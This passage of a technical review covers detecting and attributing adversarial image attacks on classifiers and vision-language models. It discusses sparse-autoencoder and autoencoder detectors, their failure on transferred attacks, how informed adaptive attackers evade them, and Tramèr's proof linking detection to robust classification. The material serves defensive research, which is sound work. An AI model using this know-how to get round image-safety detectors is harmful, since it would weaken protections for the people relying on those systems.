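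The real codes also differ greatly in capacity. Wójcik and colleagues compressed a whole feature map into 64 numbers. A sparse autoencoder with 64 active entries per token uses 16,384 numbers for an image of 256 tokens, and the active entries can differ from token to token.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can preserve the effect of an attack. They attacked a CLIP vision transformer with changes of at most 0.02 per pixel value, using images that it classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. They then replaced the activations at one layer with the reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 entries. At layers 2, 5 and 8, accuracy on clean images stayed at 99%, while accuracy on attacked images rose from zero to only 1–2%.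 At layer 11, accuracy was 86% on clean images and 11% on attacked ones.

So the reconstruction kept most of what caused the errors. The reconstruction error may still have changed, since other parts of the perturbation might have been lost. But Stevinson and colleagues attacked class labels, so a sparse code can preserve an attack even when the attacker isn't trying to produce a particular description.

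The attacker's goal could still contribute. M-Attack and FOA-Attack pull an image's features toward those of a real photograph, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary images should rebuild such features well. This explanation works best for late layers and successful attacks. It doesn't fit the Bard version of SSA-CWA, which has no target photograph. The difference between convolutional networks and transformers is another possible cause. Varying the code size on one model, with the same attacks, would show how much the code itself matters.

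### Why early layers did well

The success of the first vision block also seems to conflict with Wójcik and colleagues' results, in which most attacks stood out in the last layers. Sparse autoencoders don't always favour early layers, however. Gorton and Lewis trained them on ResNet18, a convolutional classifier, and counted active code entries for 100,000 images per condition. Their published averages give these ratios of attacked to clean images:

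| Layer | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Stage 1 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| Stage 2 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Stage 3 | 1.03 | 1.39 |
| Stage 4 | 1.02 | 2.79 |

FGSM was most visible early in the network and nearly disappeared by the last stage, where PGD more than doubled the number of active entries. Wójcik and colleagues saw the same contrast between FGSM and most other attacks with a very different type of autoencoder, so the best layer for finding an attack seems to depend more on the attack than on the type of autoencoder.

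Perturbation size may explain part of the conflict. FOA-Attack's standard limit of 16/255 is large enough to disturb fine texture, and in the classifier studies described earlier, late layers helped mainly with minimal perturbations such as DeepFool's.

Transferring the attack from CLIP to Qwen may also matter. A perturbation computed on CLIP follows the directions that CLIP amplifies, which only partly match those that Qwen's vision encoder amplifies. It should therefore grow less as it passes through Qwen than an attack computed on Qwen itself, and leave a weaker trace in the late layers. Testing attacks computed directly on Qwen could settle this.

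### Code changes without matching harm

A change in an image's sparse code doesn't show how badly the image misled the model. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, trained a vision transformer further on blurred or noisy photographs. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. They then fitted sparse autoencoders near the end of the original and retrained models and compared each image's codes before and after blurring. The similarities had nearly the same distribution in both models, although the retrained model was much more accurate on blurred images.

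A detector that counts code entries might therefore keep flagging a disturbance that the model has learned to tolerate. The evidence is indirect, because Gao and colleagues tested only blur and noise, and the training data for their autoencoders included corrupted images.

Other researchers use sparse codes to recognise or correct unusual inputs. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Tseng, 2025) found that these codes can help detect images unlike the training data. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports state-of-the-art defence against typographic attacks, which mislead a model with words placed in the picture.

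*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to models that control robots from camera images and instructions. The attacker places a patterned patch in the camera's view. Horiba and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on clean runs, switched the patch on and off, and picked the code entry whose activation changed most consistently with it. They detected the patch, however, with a linear classifier on ordinary hidden states. For the robot model π0.5, the classifier caught 82–85% of patched frames and flagged fewer than 1% of clean ones.

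The system uses the sparse code only for the repair. When the classifier detects a patch, the system subtracts part of the chosen entry's contribution, λzⱼdⱼ, from every token, with λ between 0.2 and 0.3 for π0.5. When the patch appeared ten times per run, this raised task success from 26.0% to 32.4% over 500 runs. Applying the same correction constantly on clean runs lowered success from 54.4% to 35.2%, so the entry also matters for normal behaviour. When the patch stayed in view throughout, the defence reduced success from 12.4% to 9.0%.

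The classifier also flagged some patches that were not attacks. It flagged every frame with a patch of random noise, but only 6% of frames with a white patch and 2% of those with a black one. Fine texture may have been the main cue, as Wang and colleagues suspect for the early layers of Qwen.

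## Do these methods hold up on new attacks and informed attackers?

Most of the scores in the earlier sections come from favourable conditions. The researchers generated the test attacks themselves, usually with the same methods and victim models as the training attacks, and didn't design them to evade the defence. Performance can drop sharply when the methods or models differ, or when the attacker adapts to the defence. An autoencoder trained only on clean data needs no training attacks, but it sometimes reconstructs unfamiliar inputs well enough to miss an attack.

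### Attacks from another source

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection*, trained detectors on attacks computed on the network they wanted to protect, a ResNet18, and tested them on attacks computed on other networks. The detectors included the Mahalanobis method and their own, which rebuilds the input with a variational autoencoder trained on clean images, then compares a network's feature maps for the original and rebuilt images. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10, averaged over six versions of each detector, each trained on a different attack.

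| Victim model of the test attacks | Mahalanobis | Autoencoder, ResNet18 features | Autoencoder, separate network's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protected ResNet18 | 87.7% | 91.8% | 87.1% |
| One other network | 80.3% | 88.9% | 88.6% |
| Two other networks together | 70.8% | 85.1% | 87.6% |
| One adversarially trained network | 60.4% | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Two adversarially trained networks together | 48.4% | 51.8% | 66.5% |

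Changing the architecture did little harm to the autoencoder detectors, but adversarial training of the victim model hurt all of them. In the last row, the Mahalanobis method did slightly worse than guessing. It fell less on CIFAR-100, from 82.3% to 61.1%.

Gao and colleagues blame the detectors' reliance on the protected network, which supplies both the training attacks and the feature maps. The last column supports this explanation, as does a test with features from SimCLR, a network trained without labels. The SimCLR version reached 90.6% in the hardest setting but only 75.2% on attacks from two ordinary networks.

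The strength of the training attacks also mattered. In the hardest setting, one version scored 87.2% when trained on PGD with a limit of 2/255 and 57.4% when the limit was 8/255. The order reversed for attacks from a single ordinary network, with 60.0% for the 2/255 limit and 92.0% for 8/255. A defender who doesn't know where attacks will come from therefore can't choose the right strength in advance. These drops may overstate the practical harm, because AUROC counts every transferred image equally, including any that failed to fool the ResNet18.

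Extractors have a similar problem. The one that Dong and colleagues trained on Carlini–Wagner images was no better than chance at detecting PGD and DeepFool. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how well attribution carries over to new attacks. Its system estimates the perturbation in pixels, then identifies properties of the victim model such as filter size, activation function and the share of weights removed by pruning. It carried over best between similar attacks, from one L∞ gradient attack to another or from one L2 attack to another. Training on four attacks together helped with most others, but not with Square Attack, which depends little on the victim model's weights. Even when trained on Square Attack and given the true perturbation, the system was right only about 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

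Yao and colleagues also found that a victim model is hard to identify when its attacks transfer easily to other models. Attacks transferred well between networks that differed only in pruning, and the system often confused those networks. An attack that was computed on another network and fooled the defender's has already transferred, so an investigator would probably find its victim model hard to identify.

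A detector trained without attack examples may still fail on new attacks. *MagNet* (2017) describes a defence built from pixel-level autoencoders trained without attacks, and argues that training this way makes the defence generalise well. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested it with attacks that limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes. These attacks easily got past MagNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the attacker designed them for an undefended network and didn't know about the defence.

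### Compression and resizing

Websites and messaging services often compress or resize images, which alters a perturbation before a defender sees it. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often restored the correct label after a small FGSM perturbation, but not after a larger one. A perturbation that still fools the network after compression may have lost the detail that identifies its source.

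None of the extractor studies discussed so far seems to report testing images that were compressed or resized after the attack. Nicholson and Emanuele's JPEG fingerprint looks especially fragile. It is the difference between the attacked image and a compressed copy, and compressing an image a second time at the same quality changes very little. If a website had already compressed the image that way, the fingerprint would be almost empty. Resizing would blur FGSM's uniform step, much as average pooling does. Researchers could measure both effects by compressing and resizing their existing test images at several settings and rerunning the same classifiers.

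### Attackers who know of the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is completely specified. The attacker may use any knowledge of the defence and must respect only the agreed limits, such as the maximum change per pixel. If the developers later change the defence, they need a new adaptive test.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. Informed attackers evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

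One of the ten was the detector that Metzen and colleagues attached to feature maps inside a ResNet. It caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of images from Carlini–Wagner attacks not designed to evade it, and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. An informed attacker defeated it completely. Another detector estimated how typical an image's features were in the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images scored as more typical than the originals, which fits the earlier suspicion that a fully successful attack produces ordinary deep features.

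The guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues kept accuracy on ImageNet at 75.2% against attacks of up to 4/255 that were designed without taking the denoiser into account. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) tested it against an attacker who knew both the denoiser and the classifier. At the same limit, accuracy fell to 0%, and the attacker could always produce any wrong label they chose.

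Developers responded to such results by running adaptive tests of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, almost all of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. Stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of an undefended network. One of them was odds-testing, the noise-based detector that Wójcik and colleagues used for comparison. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it. An adaptive test therefore gives only an upper limit on a defence's robustness, which a better attack may lower.

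Yun and colleagues' detector, which combines Recovery Testing and Logit-layer Testing, looked almost perfect against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. They also tested it against adaptive attacks, measuring robust accuracy, the share of correctly classified images for which an attack could not both change the label and escape detection. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, robust accuracy was only 21–23% when the threshold flagged 5% of clean images. It rose to 69–75% when the threshold flagged half of all clean images.

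Rival detectors did no better overall. Under another adaptive attack with the same limit and a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined detector's robust accuracy was 33.7%, BEYOND's was 13.8%, and four older detectors scored zero. With a smaller limit of 0.01, BEYOND did better, at 88.4% compared with the combined detector's 75.4%.

Adding the combined detector to an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy to about 93%. Most of that gain probably comes from the classifier, because BEYOND improved almost as much, from 19.5% with an ordinary classifier to 93.2% with an adversarially trained one (both at a 25% false-alarm rate).

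Many of the other systems seem never to have been tested against an informed attacker in published work. These include the feature-map extractor of Guo and colleagues, the layer-wise autoencoders of Wójcik and colleagues, SAEgis, and the pixel extractors of Souri and colleagues and of Ambati and colleagues. Class-discriminative denoising is an exception. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* reports that the method remained effective against adaptive attacks, but the method's own developers ran that test, and Tramèr and colleagues found tests of this kind unreliable.

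### Why an autoencoder is itself open to attack

An attacker who has the whole system needs an image that gets the wrong label and also has a low reconstruction error. The classifier's layers, the encoder and the decoder are all neural networks, so the error changes smoothly, or nearly so, as the pixels change. The attacker can therefore use backpropagation, the same method that trains the autoencoder, to compute how each pixel affects the error. A photograph with 150,528 adjustable values usually leaves plenty of room to meet both conditions.

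Making a defence random or non-differentiable doesn't necessarily help. Athalye and Carlini also tested Pixel Deflection, which randomly replaces pixels with their neighbours, and its accuracy fell to 0% as well. Keeping the autoencoder's weights secret isn't enough either. MagNet's developers claimed security only against attackers who knew of the defence but not its parameters. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past it under those conditions 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

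The extra condition can make the attacker's task harder. Yun and colleagues compared the pixel changes that most favour a wrong label with those that most reduce the Recovery Testing score. On 1,000 attacked images, the median cosine between the two was −0.76, which means they pointed in strongly opposed directions. But this is a local measurement, and the low robust accuracy shows that attackers could still often achieve both aims.

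Attribution systems are neural networks too, so an informed attacker might fool them by making an attack resemble the work of a different tool instead of hiding it. Nicholson and Emanuele explicitly assumed that nobody would attack their classifier, which was reasonable for a first test but leaves this possibility open.

### Is detection easier than classification?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting attacked images is closely linked to labeling them correctly, although many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier. Suppose a system labels a clean image x correctly and, for every image within distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. This system can be turned into a classifier that labels every image within ε/2 of x correctly, with no alarms.

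The classifier first runs the detector on the attacked image x′. If the detector raises no alarm, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that raises no alarm and uses that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and raises no alarm. Any image it finds is at most ε from x, where the detector either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. Since the image raised no alarm, its label is correct. For example, a robust detector for changes of up to 8/255 implies a robust classifier for changes of up to 4/255. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

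The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as the L∞ and L2 distances do. It doesn't cover adversarial patches, whose size is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels they change. It also concerns the worst possible attack within ε, so it doesn't apply to a detector that is claimed to catch only FGSM.

The proof's biggest limitation is that nobody can carry out the search efficiently for a deep network, so it doesn't provide a practical classifier. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power, and the construction needs no extra training data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but not on new ones. He acknowledges that it isn't known whether unlimited computing power could close that gap. If it could, detection might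 be much easier in practice than classification.

The theorem can be used to check published claims. For each of fourteen detectors, Tramèr calculated a lower limit on the robust accuracy it implied by subtracting its false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. Twelve of the detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. For example, the Mahalanobis method's results for perturbations of size 20/255 implied at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, where the best known classifier had 59%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, so the tests were probably too weak.

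Passing the check doesn't show that a detector is robust. Odds-testing passed, with an implied accuracy of 66% against the best classifier's 79%, but Tramèr and colleagues had already circumvented it. The check also needs error rates at a particular threshold, so an AUROC alone, the main result in most studies of feature-map autoencoders, isn't enough.

The 93% that Yun and colleagues obtained with an adversarially trained classifier is at least plausible. If that classifier labels 85% of clean images correctly, the implied robust accuracy is at least 0.85 × 93% − 5%, or about 74%. That is below the 79% that the best classifier reached at half the distance in 2021.

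### Anomalies that autoencoders rebuild well

Bouman and Heskes (2025) showed in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* that an autoencoder can reconstruct some inputs almost perfectly even if they are far from all its training data.

The proof is simplest for a linear autoencoder. Let the columns of V be the d directions that it keeps, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The autoencoder rebuilds an input z, written as a row of numbers, as zVVᵀ. Now take any input of the form z = cVᵀ, where c is a list of d numbers. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

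zVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = z

The reconstruction error is zero no matter how large c is. In the earlier example of an autoencoder that keeps only the horizontal coordinate, (6, 0) and (6,000, 0) both have zero error.

Networks with ReLU units can behave in the same way. Far enough from the training data, moving further out may no longer switch any unit on or off, so the network acts like a linear one. Networks with sigmoid units have less of this problem because the units flatten out at extreme values, but they can still reconstruct inputs well in the gap between two groups of training data.

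Bouman and Heskes confirmed the problem on MNIST with a convolutional autoencoder whose code had two numbers. They trained it on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then chose a code away from those of the training images and decoded it. The resulting image resembled none of the three digits, but its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for real images was 1.61.

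Code length, the second measurement that Wójcik and colleagues used, could catch an input like (6,000, 0). It would be less likely to catch the mixed digit, whose code lay between the two classes and only about 0.6 from zero.

Whether the failure occurred depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. Regions of low error sometimes vanished after one round of training and came back after the next, so good results on known anomalies don't rule out the failure. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructs well before relying on it.

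They didn't test autoencoders on feature maps, and their artificial pictures didn't have to stay close to a real photograph. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 may be unable to reach such a region. But feature maps can change much more than pixels, so the attacker may have more room in deep layers.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of clean images, the false-alarm rate that SAEgis aims for. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, a million images give:

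| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 19,998 |

Only 95 of the 20,093 alarms, about 0.5%, are real. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, about 98% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean image in 10,500. Few published tests are large enough to measure such a low rate. A test would need about 30,000 clean images, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. The tests of SAEgis used 100 clean images each.

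A second detector could help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both detectors would flag 90 real attacks and 400 clean images, so 18% of the joint alarms would be real. In practice, both detectors are likely to flag the same unusual photographs, so the improvement would be smaller.

### What defenders can still gain

A detector that can't stop every attack could still be worthwhile if it makes attacks harder, but the published increases in perturbation size are modest. Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations 37% longer on MNIST and 50% longer on CIFAR-10 to get past MagNet. For the detector of Metzen and colleagues, the length rose by 34%, to 0.227. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of that length changes each pixel value by only about one brightness level.

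The attacker's need for information may be a greater obstacle. *CAAD 2018* (2018) notes that the guided denoiser withstood the existing transfer attacks in the NIPS 2017 contest, though it failed against informed attackers. Yun and colleagues also tried an attack that used only the classifier's outputs and made 1,000 queries per image. Robust accuracy was 5.5% without their detector and 97.6% with it, at a 5% false-alarm rate. If intermediate queries also raise alarms, an operator could look for accounts with unusually many alarms, which would partly overcome the problem of rare attacks.

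Athalye and Carlini consider it far from sufficient to protect against attackers who are unaware of the defence, because any serious attacker would expect one and try to get around it. Many earlier schemes already protected against unaware attackers. The objection is strongest for public models and valuable targets, and weaker where most attackers only run existing tools.

Attribution after an incident is less demanding than live detection. An investigator can spend days on a single image, run slow methods and ask experts to review the result. The image is also already under suspicion, and attacks are more common among suspicious images than the one in 10,000 assumed for live detection.

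More time also makes it possible to look for the original photograph. If the investigator finds it, subtraction gives the true perturbation and no extractor is needed. Nicholson and Emanuele identified the attack and its settings with 99.4% accuracy from true perturbations, compared with 85% from JPEG fingerprints. Yao and colleagues found similar gaps when identifying the victim model's properties, where guessing would give 33%:

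| Attack | From the attacked image | From the extractor's estimate | From the true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, 8/255 | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 8/255 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD, L2 norm of 0.25 | 35.6% | 35.7% | 99.7% |

On the faintest attack, the extractor was almost useless, while using the true perturbation identified nearly everything. For such attacks, finding the original could help far more than modestly improving the extractor.

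A reviewer who has the original could also run suspected attacks on it and compare the results. FGSM would give an exact match with the right settings, but for PGD with a random start, the reviewer would have to compare general patterns.
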